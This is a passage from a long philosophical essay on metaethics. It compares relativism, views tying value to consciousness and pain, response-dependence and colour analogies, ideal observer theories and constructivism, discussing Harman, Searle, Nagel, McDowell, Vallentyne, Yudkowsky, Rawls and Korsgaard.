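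| Kölbel's relativism | Eating meat is wrong, which can be true from one perspective and false from another | Yes, according to Kölbel | Not if each is right from their own perspective |

Contextualism is less plausible here than it was for liquorice, especially if Ann and Ben run a school kitchen together and have to agree on what it serves. Some contextualists reply that moral disagreement is a conflict between what people want or approve of, so people can really disagree even if both sides speak truly. If Ann and Ben share basic standards, they may also contradict each other. For example, they may both think it wrong to cause needless suffering but disagree about whether farming causes it.

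Ann probably can't sincerely call Ben faultless. She can say that he is honest, has thought hard and knows what happens in a slaughterhouse. But if she believes that eating meat is wrong, she has to regard what he says as false. She could add that it is true from his perspective, but she may mean only that it fits his other values, as some people in the surveys of ordinary people may have meant.

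Kölbel's point about how we learn to talk also suggests that many moral disagreements are not faultless. Parents who let a child dislike sprouts will not let the child think tormenting the cat is fine. Other cases are less clear. Many vegetarians, for example, teach their children to respect friends who eat meat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Wong observes that people sometimes find an opponent's moral view reasonable because they are unsure that their own is the only right one. But Ann can be unsure whether she or her opponent is right without believing that both are.

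An anti-realist may say that Ann and Ben are plainly both faultless, and that this counts against realism. Enoch compares such cases to two people who get different answers to a sum. Even if we can't find a mistake, we conclude that at least one of them made one, because we already believe that sums have one right answer. A realist can reason the same way about Ann and Ben. Enoch concedes that the appearance of faultlessness has some weight for people who have not taken a side, and that realists may need to explain what misled the person who is wrong.

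### Harman's frames of reference

Gilbert Harman defended a form of relativism modelled on physics. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* quotes his main claim that "wrong" is short for "wrong in relation to moral framework M". In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman imagines Jill looking down from Saturn and saying that he is moving. She is right relative to a frame of reference fixed to Saturn, and he is also right to say that he is sitting still relative to the Earth. Neither frame shows whether he is *really* moving. Harman thinks an act can likewise be wrong relative to one moral framework but not another, and that no framework is the correct one.

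Physicists gave up absolute motion because the laws of physics work equally well in any two frames that move steadily relative to each other, so no experiment can show which one is at rest. A relativist needs a comparably good reason to treat all moral frameworks as equal. The usual reason is that nobody has shown any single morality to be valid for everyone, but David Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* concedes that this does not prove that no such morality exists.

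Moral frameworks also come from people, unlike frames of reference. Joyce's example of caste duties shows that something can be relative without depending on what anyone thinks, but Harman's frameworks do depend on people. Harman held that "You ought to keep your word" implies that you have a motive to keep it. He thought people usually have such motives because they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave, so these judgements apply only to those who have agreed. He therefore rejects stance-independence as well as absolutism.

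The comparison with motion also brings back the problem of lost disagreement. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lessons from Einstein on Ethics* (2005) describes a woman on a train who says she is sitting still, while someone beside the track says she is speeding along. Nobody would investigate which of them is correct. If Ann and Ben were like these two, they would have nothing to argue about. Harman suggested that relativists might adopt a way of speaking in which each person judges others' moral claims by her own framework. Ann could then use the language of disagreement and call Ben's claim false. They would still have a practical reason to speak this way, because they have to decide what the school will serve.

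Another objection is that "wrong in relation to Ben's framework" only describes a framework. Ann can agree that Ben's framework permits eating meat and still have to decide whether to eat it. Relativists reply that when one member of a group says "wrong for us" to another, the phrase does give both of them guidance. This reply works for people who accept the group's standards, but "wrong for us" gives no guidance to someone who is questioning those standards.

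### The reformer who is wrong by definition

If slavery is wrong in a society only when the society's moral code forbids it, then an abolitionist who calls slavery wrong where the code permits it is saying something false, however good her arguments are. That is a serious objection to the view, since we usually think reformers can be right before anyone agrees with them.

Relativists can reply that a society may misunderstand its own code. They can say, for example, that American abolitionists before the Civil War were appealing to their society's most basic standards. This may be true of the United States, but a society's basic standards could really endorse slavery, and relativism would still imply that its abolitionists were wrong.

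Another reply is that the true standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. But it is hard to say why only members' acceptance should count. If the theory counts everyone who is reasonable and well-informed, and they would all accept the same standards, it is no longer relativist in any interesting way. Harman's appeal to agreement has a similar difficulty, because people with little power may prudently accept terrible terms to avoid something worse, and their acceptance doesn't make the terms fair.

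Relativists have to say which group sets the standard, since a woman may belong to a church that condemns abortion and a country that accepts it. If moral truth is instead relative to each person, an abolitionist in a slaveholding society is no longer wrong by definition. But a slaveholder can then be right by his own standards, and the theory loses what many relativists see as its main advantage, a shared standard by which a group's members can be right or wrong.

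On a theory like MacFarlane's, we judge the past by our own standards, so we can say that an abolitionist was right even if everyone around her disagreed. Slaveholders judging her by their own standards would have said she was wrong, and on this theory nothing beyond the two sets of standards makes our verdict better than theirs.

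## Comparing moral value with consciousness

One argument for relativism is that morality exists only because minds do, and anything that exists only because minds do must be a matter of opinion. Pain is a counterexample to the second premise, since a doctor can be wrong about whether a patient has a headache.

### Searle's two senses of "subjective"

John Searle called pain subjective in its way of existing. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, Searle (2014) recalls neurobiologists telling him that nobody could study consciousness scientifically, because science is objective and consciousness is subjective. He thinks they made a similar mistake by using "subjective" in two senses at once.

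The epistemic sense of "objective" and "subjective" applies to claims. Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, gives the example "Bill Clinton weighs 210 pounds", which is epistemically objective because investigators can settle it whatever they feel about Clinton. The ontological sense applies to how things exist. Searle calls pain subjective in this sense because pains and itches would not exist if nothing were alive, whereas mountains would. Scientific claims need to be epistemically objective, and claims about pain can be, such as those in neurology textbooks that explain what causes pain and how to treat it.

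Something can be subjective in one sense but not the other. "She is in pain" is about something that exists only in experience, but its truth doesn't depend on how the speaker feels. "Asparagus is tasty" is about a vegetable, which can exist without minds, but whether the sentence is true depends on the speaker's tastes. So a fact can be mind-dependent but stance-independent, and even if moral facts depend on minds, it doesn't follow that they are a matter of opinion.

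The asparagus example comes from a blog post by the philosopher Joseph Dowd (2011), *Searle's concept of ontological subjectivity*, which criticises Searle for conflating two kinds of dependence on minds. A pain is a state of mind, whereas being president of the United States is not, although nobody would be president if everyone forgot that the office existed. Searle calls things like the presidency, money and marriage observer-relative, and says they contain an element of ontological subjectivity. Dowd thinks this blurs an important difference, because a person's pain does not depend on anyone recognising it.

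| | Is it a state of mind? | Does it depend on how people regard it? | Does the truth of claims about it vary with the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A migraine | Yes | No | No |
| The US presidency | No | Yes | No |
| The tastiness of asparagus | No, according to Dowd | Yes | Yes |

Wrongness could belong in any of these rows or in none. Someone who thinks a society's code makes acts wrong treats wrongness like the presidency. A non-naturalist would reject all three comparisons, and an error theorist would say there is nothing to classify.

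Searle's distinction cannot settle which of them is right. His examples of epistemically subjective claims are that Clinton is a good president and that Van Gogh was a better painter than Gauguin. Both are evaluations, and metaethicists disagree about whether evaluations can be objectively true. Searle also defines epistemic objectivity by whether people can settle a claim, but a claim can be true even if nobody can settle it. For example, there is a true answer to whether Caesar had a headache on his twenty-first birthday, though nobody can now find it out.

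The American philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the other half of the distinction in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), calling "subjective ontology" extravagant at best and possibly incoherent. He thinks that minds, including what goes on in them, are an objective part of the world, which scientists can investigate from the outside. This is a serious disagreement about consciousness, but it doesn't support the inference that whatever depends on minds is mere opinion, because Dennett also thinks that there are objective facts about people's experiences.

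Even so, the comparison with pain gives no reason to think moral facts exist. People believe in pain because they have felt it, and a realist who uses the comparison has to say what gives people a similar reason to believe in moral facts.

### Nagel on stepping back

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), treats objectivity as a matter of degree. A person begins with how things look from where she is. She can then step back and form a picture of the world that includes her and explains why things look that way to her. From a field, for example, the sun appears to cross the sky. Someone who knows that she is standing on a turning planet has a more objective view, since it depends less on her position and explains what she first saw. Physicists step back further when they describe light by its wavelength, because a creature without eyes could understand that description.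 Nagel thinks even the most objective view can be incomplete. A full account of a bat's nervous system, for instance, would leave out what it is like to be the bat.

Nagel applies the same method to reasons for action. A person can step back from her own wants, consider herself as one individual among many, and ask which of her reasons still seem to be reasons. Nagel thinks a realist about reasons needs to claim only that people can be right or wrong about what they have reason to do. He therefore thinks that Mackie, who found the idea of values too strange to accept, was wrong to look for them among the things in the world.

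Nagel's main test case is pain. Hardly anyone denies that a man with a bad headache has a reason to want it to stop. Nagel claims that everyone else has one too, because the headache is bad on account of how it feels, and it would feel just as bad in somebody else's head. If only the man had a reason to want relief, then on taking a detached view of himself he would have to conclude that it didn't matter whether he went on suffering. Nagel finds this very hard to accept. He doesn't think all reasons are shared in this way. Someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to train, but her longing need not give other people a reason to want her to reach the top.

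An egoist can also step back, and may conclude that each sufferer has a reason to end his own pain but nobody has a reason to care about anyone else's. This position is cold but consistent. Even if everyone agreed with Nagel, that would not prove that the reason is stance-independent, since people might agree because humans are sympathetic animals. His argument is strongest against someone who already thinks his own pain should matter to others, such as someone who resents a passer-by for ignoring it.

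### Pain as badness itself

In her doctoral thesis, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), Sharon Hewitt (now Sharon Hewitt Rawlette) argues that all pleasant experiences, from bodily pleasure to a sense that life is meaningful, share a felt quality, which is goodness. Pain, fear and despair share the opposite quality, badness. In her view, people get their concepts of good and bad by feeling these qualities, much as they get the concept of red by seeing red things, and acts and objects are good or bad only through the experiences they lead to. Nagel, who advised her on the thesis along with Street, holds that pain gives people reasons, but he does not say that badness is something we feel.

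On this view, value depends on minds but not on what anyone thinks of it. Suppose a monk whips himself and judges that his pain is good. Hewitt would say the pain is bad in itself as long as it hurts in the ordinary way, though it might have good effects.

Street used pain to pose a dilemma for realists. If a man came to enjoy the sensation that other people call pain, a realist could say that it is bad even for him, which is hard to believe. Or she could say that a sensation is pain only if the person having it dislikes it, but then its badness seems to depend on an attitude. Christine Korsgaard made the related point that tranquillisers and lying down make pain less horrible although the sensations stay the same. There is medical evidence that the sensation and the distress can separate. Some patients report, after taking morphine or having frontal lobe surgery, that the pain is still there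 but has stopped bothering them.

Hewitt accepts that pain usually has two parts, a sensation and a negative reaction to it. But she thinks the reaction is itself a feeling, and that this feeling is bad without any further reaction to *it*. The man who enjoys the sensation lacks the bad feeling, so she need not say that his experience is bad. Everyone in this dispute can agree that a pain the person doesn't mind is not bad, so the morphine patients do not show who is right. The disagreement is about whether minding a pain is a feeling or an inclination to fight the sensation. To support her view, Hewitt cites patients who felt dread when their temporal lobes were electrically stimulated but could not say what they dreaded. These cases are good evidence that people can feel bad without passing judgement on anything, but they do not settle whether such a feeling gives anyone a reason to act.

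G. E. Moore would have said that we can always sensibly ask whether a pleasure is good. Hewitt replies that the question seems open because we also call things good for their effects. For example, a drinker can wonder whether his pleasure is good because he has in mind the harm to his liver. She decides what ought to happen, all things considered, by adding up everyone's good and bad experiences, since it would be arbitrary to leave anyone's out, and so arrives at classical utilitarianism.

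### From "feels bad" to "is bad"

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reaches much the same conclusion by way of moral disagreement. His example is the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as part of a happy ending. If morality is objective, at least one side in every moral disagreement is mistaken, so there must be a great deal of moral error. Sinhababu infers that most ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable and that we should keep only beliefs that come from a reliable one. He thinks introspection is the only candidate, and his argument for it has four steps:

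1. People who attend to their own experiences can usually tell what they are like. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher well known for doubting introspection, accepts that we can tell whether we are in serious pain.
2. A person who attends to a pleasure finds that it is good, just as a person who attends to the experience of seeing a lemon finds that it is bright.
3. An exactly similar experience would have the same features in anyone else, so other people's pleasures are good as well.
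4. Pleasure is therefore objectively good, and anyone who denies this is mistaken. The same reasoning shows that pain is bad.

Sinhababu thinks the belief that pleasure is good also survives Street's evolutionary argument. Animals that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings, so natural selection favoured accurate introspection, and this belief is a by-product of it.

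The argument assumes that morality is objective. Expressivists and constructivists need not accept that one side in every moral disagreement has made an error, so the argument cannot persuade them that there are objective values. It can help realists decide which of their moral beliefs to keep.

The weak point for realists is the second step, from "feels good" to "is good". "Feels good" describes an experience, while "is good" implies that there is a reason to bring the experience about. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a nihilist who agrees that pleasure feels good, and that he could not be wrong about how it feels, but who sees no reason to promote it. Carlsmith argues that introspection cannot refute this nihilist, whatever goodness is. If goodness is a further, non-natural fact about pleasure, then it is not part of how pleasure feels in the way that brightness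 is part of how yellow looks. If "good" means "pleasant", then introspection does reveal goodness, but only because of that definition, and introspection cannot show whether the definition is correct.

In another of Carlsmith's cases, Phoebe has refused in writing to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant but wholly simulated life. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Wendell sees this and is sure that it is wrong, whether or not it increases the total pleasure in the world. He is also sure that the pleasure of his own hot bath is good. To persuade him to drop the first judgement but keep the second, a hedonist has to show that introspection supports the claim that this pleasure is good, not just the claim that the bath is pleasant.

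To close this gap, Sinhababu holds that to call something good is to say that feelings such as hope and delight represent it accurately. He suggests that these feelings represent whatever shares their pleasant character, as one person's sympathetic sadness represents a friend's sadness. If so, delight represents pleasure, and so pleasure is good. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he argues similarly that what is good should please every possible moral perceiver, and that only pleasure does. But feelings do not always represent what they resemble. Fear of a bear is unpleasant, yet it seems to represent the bear as dangerous, and the danger does not resemble the fear. Sinhababu's case that introspection detects *moral* value depends on this part of his theory, but he leaves its defence for another occasion.

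Defenders of the introspective argument can still ask what it would be like to be in agony and see no reason to want it to stop. This is hard to imagine sincerely, and that difficulty supports their view better than any definition of "good" does. But it supports the sufferer's reason to end the agony much more than anyone else's. An anti-realist will also say that the sufferer has this reason because he wants relief so badly.

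### Explaining away consciousness and explaining away morality

Harman and Street argue that we can explain why people make moral judgements without assuming that those judgements are true. A similar argument can be made against the belief that we are conscious. In "The Meta-Problem of Consciousness" (2018), David Chalmers asks why people think and say that they have experiences which no physical account captures. Saying so is a physical event, so it presumably has a physical explanation. If that explanation works without mentioning any non-physical experience, people would say the same things even if they had none, and their belief starts to look unjustified. Philosophers called illusionists conclude that such experience is an illusion the brain produces about its own workings. Chalmers disagrees, but he has said that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist.

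Some realists might welcome the parallel. Almost nobody will stop believing that they are conscious because of an argument like this, so perhaps nobody should give up moral realism because of one either. But that follows only if the argument fails for the same reason in both cases, and there may be a reply that works only for consciousness. According to *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*, a person can be justified in believing that she has an experience because she is directly acquainted with it, even if the experience did not cause the belief. If she seems to herself to be in agony, she can hardly be wrong. Moral realists cannot say the same about wrongness, because they hold that slavery was wrong even though it seemed permissible to many slaveholders.

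This explains the appeal of locating value in experience, where how things seem is closest to how they are. But that closeness applies only to how a pain feels, and the nihilist accepts that the pain feels terrible but denies that it is bad.

Moral beliefs also vary more than beliefs about pain. Street's lions would have had very different values from ours, and people in the same town have disagreed about slavery, though slaveholders and abolitionists agreed that toothache hurts. So an explanation of moral beliefs has to account for conflicting judgements, at least some of which are false if realism is true, whereas beliefs about pain mostly agree.

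The parallel holds better between materialism about the mind and naturalism about ethics. A materialist can say that pain is a process in the brain, so a physical explanation of why someone says "I'm in pain" does include her pain. Ethical naturalists argue similarly when they identify goodness with something that affects what people do. This identification is harder to make for goodness, because someone in pain can indicate which state she means by attending to it, while people disagree about which natural fact "good" refers to.

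Carlsmith takes seriously the idea that the mysteries of consciousness and moral value have a common solution. Someone who believes that consciousness is non-physical, and that people talk about it because they have it, must suppose that people know about it in some way nobody yet understands. Perhaps people know about non-natural values in the same way. But this would give no special support to the claim that pleasure is valuable, because Wendell might equally know in this way that Allan wronged Phoebe. The idea also leaves the way of knowing unexplained in both cases, so it is a reason not to rule out moral knowledge but only slight evidence that anyone has it.

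If illusionists are right, the case for finding value by introspection is weaker. François Kammerer argues that introspection misdescribes experience, and that phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to have an experience) therefore lacks the special role in grounding value that people give it. Critics treat conclusions like this as a reason to reject illusionism, which they think implies that nobody really suffers. Keith Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, answers that illusionists deny only a certain theory of what consciousness is. A doctor who became an illusionist would still have patients begging her to relieve their migraines, and it is hard to believe that she would no longer have a reason to treat them. If she still has that reason, it does not depend on introspection being right about the nature of pain. It may depend instead on what the pain does to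 the patients and how much they want it to stop, which is roughly what Korsgaard and Street said.

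## Colour, ideal judges and constructed rules

People talk about the wrongness of cruelty as though it belonged to the cruel act rather than to the person judging it. The red of a mailbox likewise looks like a feature of the mailbox, yet it is hard to say what red is without mentioning how things look to people. Some philosophers have therefore compared moral value to colour. Others think people construct moral rules, somewhat as they constructed the rules of chess. On both views, moral truth depends on human beings, but a person or even a whole society can be wrong about it.

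### McDowell and Wiggins on value and colour

Mackie thought we experience values as features of the world and that this experience misleads us because the world has no such features. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell agrees that we experience values this way, but he thinks the experience seems misleading only because Mackie had a false picture of what a real value would have to be like.

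Since John Locke in the seventeenth century, philosophers have called shape and size primary qualities, and colour, taste and smell secondary ones. We can explain what it is for a table to be square without saying how it looks to anyone, but to explain what it is for a mailbox to be red, in the everyday sense, we have to say that it looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary light. McDowell argues that colours are subjective only in this way and are still there to be seen. The mailbox does not stop being red at night, and someone who takes it for brown under a street lamp is mistaken. Mackie assumed that an objective value would have to be like a shape, and a shape that called for our approval would be strange. If values are more like colours, we should expect them to be connected with human feelings, and that connection does not make them illusions.

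McDowell thought values were only partly like colours. A red thing causes people to have a certain experience, whereas a cruel act also merits horror. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, summarises the proposal as the claim that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate people. McDowell explains merit by comparing value with danger. Carbon monoxide merits fear even in a room where nobody has noticed it, and a harmless spider does not, however many people it frightens.

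The idea of merit also gives McDowell an answer to Harman, who held that an onlooker's moral outlook alone can explain her horror at seeing a cat set on fire. McDowell replies that people who share her horror think it makes sense because the act deserves it, so they cannot consistently deny that the act is horrifying. An error theorist can avoid the inconsistency by saying that the horror is understandable only as human psychology. McDowell's reply therefore works against people who endorse the horror but deny that anything is horrifying.

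The British philosopher David Wiggins defended a similar view in *A Sensible Subjectivism?*, which looks for a subjectivism that avoids extreme relativism. Wiggins thinks that some properties and responses come in pairs, such as being funny and being amused. We cannot say what is funny without mentioning amusement. We also cannot say what amusement is without mentioning the funny, since people also laugh when they are tickled or nervous. Children learn the two together. People can then criticise particular responses, as when they realise that a joke seemed funny only because they were drunk, and over time they learn to notice more. Wiggins thinks moral properties and moral feelings developed together in the same way. He accepts that this account is circular, because he is not trying to define "good" in simpler terms.

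*Value judgements* (2004), a chapter on McDowell's philosophy, reports that McDowell likens values and human sensibility to siblings rather than to parent and offspring. But two peoples who refined their feelings separately for a thousand years might end up with different pairs of values and sensibilities, and nothing in Wiggins's account guarantees that either would see the other's as an improvement.

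### Where the comparison with colour fails

Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher and a leading expressivist, pointed out several differences between values and secondary qualities. One is what happens if people change. Because of a genetic difference, the chemical PTC tastes very bitter to most people and of nothing to others. If everyone who could taste it died out, we would naturally say that PTC was no longer bitter. But if everyone who minded cruelty died out, few of us would say that cruelty was no longer wrong, and we would say instead that people had become worse.

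Colour and wrongness also differ in how we know that they supervene on other properties. Someone who thinks that two physically identical tomatoes could differ in colour may know little about light but still understands the word "red", whereas someone who thinks that two acts could differ only in that one was wrong seems not to understand "wrong". People learned that colour depends on physical properties by studying how surfaces and eyes work, but nobody needed an experiment to learn that wrongness depends on what people do, why they do it and what happens as a result.

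Millgram, in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, makes a further objection in three stanzas of comic verse. A thing's colour depends on the response it produces in someone at a distance, so we can change the colour by putting something in between, such as a coat of paint. If values worked the same way, a sufficiently advanced paintbrush could make evil deeds and evil men good. Propaganda is a crude version of this paintbrush, but a government that uses it to persuade everyone to admire a massacre has not made the massacre good.

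McDowell can reply that paint and propaganda change only the response an act elicits, not the response it merits. This is a good reply, but the idea of merit must then explain every difference between value and colour. To find out whether the massacre merits horror, we have to ask whether it was horrible, and the comparison with colour doesn't help us answer that.

Crispin Wright tests whether the best judgements about a subject fix the facts about it. He thinks colour passes, but the test leads to the same problem for cruelty, since a good judge of cruelty would already have to be humane. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that if colour passes, a suitable person's judgements make something red, and she can know that it is red because she knows her own judgements directly. McDowell's account of value explains neither what makes something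 valuable nor how we know that it is. A woman may know directly that an act horrifies her, but she doesn't know directly that it merits horror.

McDowell does not think he needs to provide a test that a person without moral feelings could apply. In his view, we decide whether a response is merited by drawing on our other responses and on what we know, much as we check one look at a thing by taking another. This seems a reasonable description of moral thinking, but as an argument for moral facts it will persuade only people who already trust their moral responses in general.

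### If everyone came to enjoy cruelty

Theories that explain a property by people's responses to it are called response-dependent. According to Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, a thing has a response-dependent property if some other feature of it makes people react to it in a typical way. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives a simple moral formula on which an act is wrong if any being of a certain sort would disapprove of it when considering it under certain conditions.

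Almost everything then depends on who the judges are. Without limits on the choice, the formula is empty because it would fit any property. For example, an object is square if perfect detectors of squareness would perceive it as square. Vallentyne suggests allowing only judges who actually exist. If the chosen judges disagree about an act, it is neither wrong nor permissible. That is tolerable occasionally, but not for most of the acts people argue about.

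Suppose "wrong" means "what normal people would condemn". Normal people condemn cruelty, so cruelty is wrong. Now suppose a gas makes everyone enjoy cruelty. Normal people no longer condemn it, so by this definition cruelty is no longer wrong. Vallentyne calls this sort of result crazy. We want to say that the gas has made people depraved, and that their reactions are irrelevant to whether cruelty is wrong.

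We can avoid this result by fixing the standard to our actual responses. "Wrong" would then mean "what we, as we actually are, would condemn". When we imagine the world after the leak, we judge it by the reactions we have now, so cruelty there is still wrong however much people enjoy it. Such a theory makes wrongness depend on our responses, but it can still be consistent with Enoch's claim that slavery would be wrong even if we approved of it.

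On an imaginary island, people have always enjoyed cruelty. Like us, they use "wrong" for what they, as they actually are, would condemn. When an islander says "Cruelty isn't wrong", she is right, because her word refers to the islanders' reactions and ours refers to our own. She doesn't contradict us, just as someone on Twin Earth doesn't contradict us by calling a different liquid "water". Fixing the standard in this way means that changes in our reactions don't affect whether our moral claims are true, but it also means that we don't disagree with the islanders.

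An ideal observer theory tries to keep both. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth described an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. On this theory, an act is wrong if such an observer would disapprove of it. The last condition is a problem because two normal people, one from our society and one from the island, might meet all the other conditions and still react differently. We could also require the observer to be benevolent, which would make cruelty wrong. But the islanders could ask why a benevolent observer is ideal, and it is hard to answer without saying that benevolence is good.

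| What "wrong" means | Would cruelty still be wrong if the gas made us all enjoy it? | Is the islander mistaken when she says that cruelty on her island isn't wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| What normal people at that time and place would condemn | No | No |
| What we, as we actually are, would condemn | Yes | No, because she means something else by "wrong" |
| What an informed, impartial and benevolent observer would condemn | Yes | Yes, if she means the same by "wrong" |
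| What merits condemnation | Yes | Yes, though she may be unable to see it |

Vallentyne argues that theories with a fixed standard, including ideal observer theories, are a form of objectivism. Chemists identify water with H2O, and facts about what fills our rivers only help to explain which substance the word refers to. In the same way, if our reactions respond to the suffering an act causes, then on a fixed theory wrongness is causing that suffering, and our reactions only explain how "wrong" came to refer to it. This would put the theory close to Boyd's and Railton's naturalism. However, Vallentyne assumes that two properties are identical if nothing could have one without the other. A defender of response-dependence who rejects that assumption can still say that the reaction makes the act wrong.

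### Whether McDowell can have it both ways

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell has to choose between answering Mackie and being a realist. If the standard for value is fixed by how we actually are, value does not change when we do, which suits a realist. But then things could be good in a world where we had changed and did not want them, so this version seems to lose the necessary connection between goodness and motivation that Mackie was attacking. Letting the standard vary with our responses keeps that connection, but then what is good changes with human feelings.

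McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, chooses the fixed standard and denies that it loses anything. In his view, Mackie's target was the idea that a value would move anyone who recognised it, barring weakness of will and the like, not that it would move just anybody. Being "as we actually are" includes having whatever abilities people need to recognise values. If we lost those abilities, values would no longer move us, but this no more threatens the reality of values than the possibility of a colour-blind humanity threatens the reality of colour.

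He adds that our understanding of values is still in progress, so the fixed standard must not imply that we already have everything right. He also denies that he is a relativist. In his view, someone may fail to see the force of a good argument without being to blame, so two people can disagree indefinitely even though one of them is right, and not merely "right for us".

This answers López de Sa's dilemma but does not settle the dispute with the islanders. McDowell can say that the islanders are blind to the wrongness of cruelty, they can say that we are blind to its charm, and each side can add that the other is blameless. On McDowell's theory, one side can be correct, but the only way to find out which is the moral reasoning that each side already trusts.

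In another paper of the same year, López de Sa draws on an argument about explanation by the philosopher Mark Johnston. If being wrong is just having a tendency to make normal people disapprove, then "People disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong" explains no more than "This pill makes people sleepy because it is a sleeping pill". Realists such as Sturgeon want moral facts to explain moral beliefs, so they have a reason to avoid the simplest response-dependent theories.

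### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, defends a version of the fixed standard for a general audience. He wanted an account of "right" definite enough to build into a machine. He begins by imagining a brain that automatically labels every group of objects by the remainder when their number is divided by five. Seventeen apples would look "two-ish" to this creature. It is true that the apples are two-ish and false that they are three-ish, even though two-ishness is not an extra physical ingredient in them.

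Yudkowsky thinks "right" works like this, except that the calculation is too large for anyone to write out. It covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present opinions only approximate what is right. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because "right" refers to the calculation and not to whatever a person happens to want.

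In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, one reader accepts that each such standard gives definite answers and asks why we should choose this one over another. Yudkowsky replies that the "should" in the question already relies on some standard. Another reader objects that people normally assume everyone means the same thing by "right", whereas on this theory two speakers may refer to different calculations. Yudkowsky hopes that humans are alike enough for their standards largely to coincide, and he accepts that no argument would move a mind that only wanted to make paperclips. Both his reply and his hope are reasonable, but the islanders are still saying something true in a language that sounds like ours, as they were under the fixed standard.

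Perhaps only some values are like colours. In *Primary and Secondary Values*, McGinn compares the badness of pain and the wrongness of murder or betrayal to shape, and values such as chastity or handshake etiquette to colour. This fits the surveys in which people treated some moral questions as having a right answer and others as matters of opinion. McGinn supports the division partly by noting that nearly everyone accepts the values compared to shape. But nearly everyone also agrees about which things are red, so agreement alone cannot show that a value is more like a shape than a colour.

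### Rules that people make

Plato's *Euthyphro* asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. Street suggests a secular version of the question, which is whether we value things because they are valuable, or they are valuable because we value them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that constructivists and response-dependence theorists both give the second answer, which makes it hard to say what is distinctive about constructivism. Roughly, response-dependence theorists look to how judges would react to an act, while constructivists look to what follows from a procedure or standpoint of practical reasoning.

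Chess shows that people can be wrong about what follows from rules they invented. For more than a century, experts believed that a player with only a king and a knight could force a draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive position. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work through every possible position in this ending and found that the side with the bishops nearly always wins.

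Money is similar. A forger's perfect banknote is counterfeit even if nobody ever finds out. But we could not all be wrong in thinking that dollar bills are money, because their being money consists largely in our accepting them. People can be wrong about how the rules apply to a particular case, but their acceptance determines what the rules are.

In the fifteenth century, chess players turned the queen from one of the weakest pieces into the strongest. Earlier players had not been wrong about how the queen moves, because the rules were different then. If moral rules worked the same way, abolishing slavery would have been a change of rules, and slaveholders would have been wrong only if slavery broke rules they already accepted. This is a problem for anyone who wants morality to be just like chess or money, so constructivists look for a starting point that people cannot simply adopt or drop.

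### Rawls's procedure

The American political philosopher John Rawls introduced the term "constructivism" into moral theory in lectures in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), he thought political debates reach a stalemate when each side claims to see the moral truth and accuses the other of blindness. McDowell's dispute with the islanders would end this way. Rawls wanted a kind of objectivity that people could reach by reasoning together about what to do, without anyone claiming privileged access to the truth.

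In Rawls's procedure, people choose the basic principles of their society in what he calls the original position. They are free and equal, and each wants to do well, but they choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing whether they are rich or poor, healthy or ill, talented or not, or which religion or ideals they hold. Someone who might turn out to be a slave will not agree to slavery, and someone who might belong to a small religious minority will insist on religious freedom. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow inequalities in wealth only if there was fair equality of opportunity and the worst off benefited from them.

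Rawls thinks the principles of justice are whatever people in the original position would agree to behind the veil of ignorance, so there are no facts about justice already there for them to detect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he contrasts dividing a cake with gambling. We know in advance that equal slices are fair, and making the person who cuts the cake choose last is a reliable way to get them. With gambling, no distribution of winnings is the fair one in advance. Whatever distribution results is fair if the bets were fair and nobody cheated, and Rawls thinks justice works the same way. A real society can still be unjust without its members realising it, because they may never have asked what they would agree to behind the veil.

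The most serious problem is explaining why the procedure has these features and not others. Rawls keeps people ignorant of their wealth because he thinks it would be unfair for the rich to use it as a bargaining advantage, which is already a moral judgement. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau presents this as a dilemma. If nothing constrains the procedure, its results are arbitrary. If moral standards constrain it, the procedure did not construct those standards, and realism seems to be true of them.

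Rawls could accept this because he was writing mainly about justice, and he later described his theory as political and neutral about the nature of morality. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes a similar approach to right and wrong. On his view, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on truths about reasons, which Scanlon holds are not constructed. A constructivist who wants to replace realism altogether has to explain reasons without assuming any.

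### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Christine Korsgaard thinks that the nature of action supplies the starting point. She argues that realism cannot explain why moral facts have authority over us. If it is simply a fact that deception is wrong, a person can still ask why that fact should stop her. Korsgaard wants an answer that the person cannot question in the same way, because it follows from her being someone who acts for reasons. Her argument has roughly these steps:

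1. Humans can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
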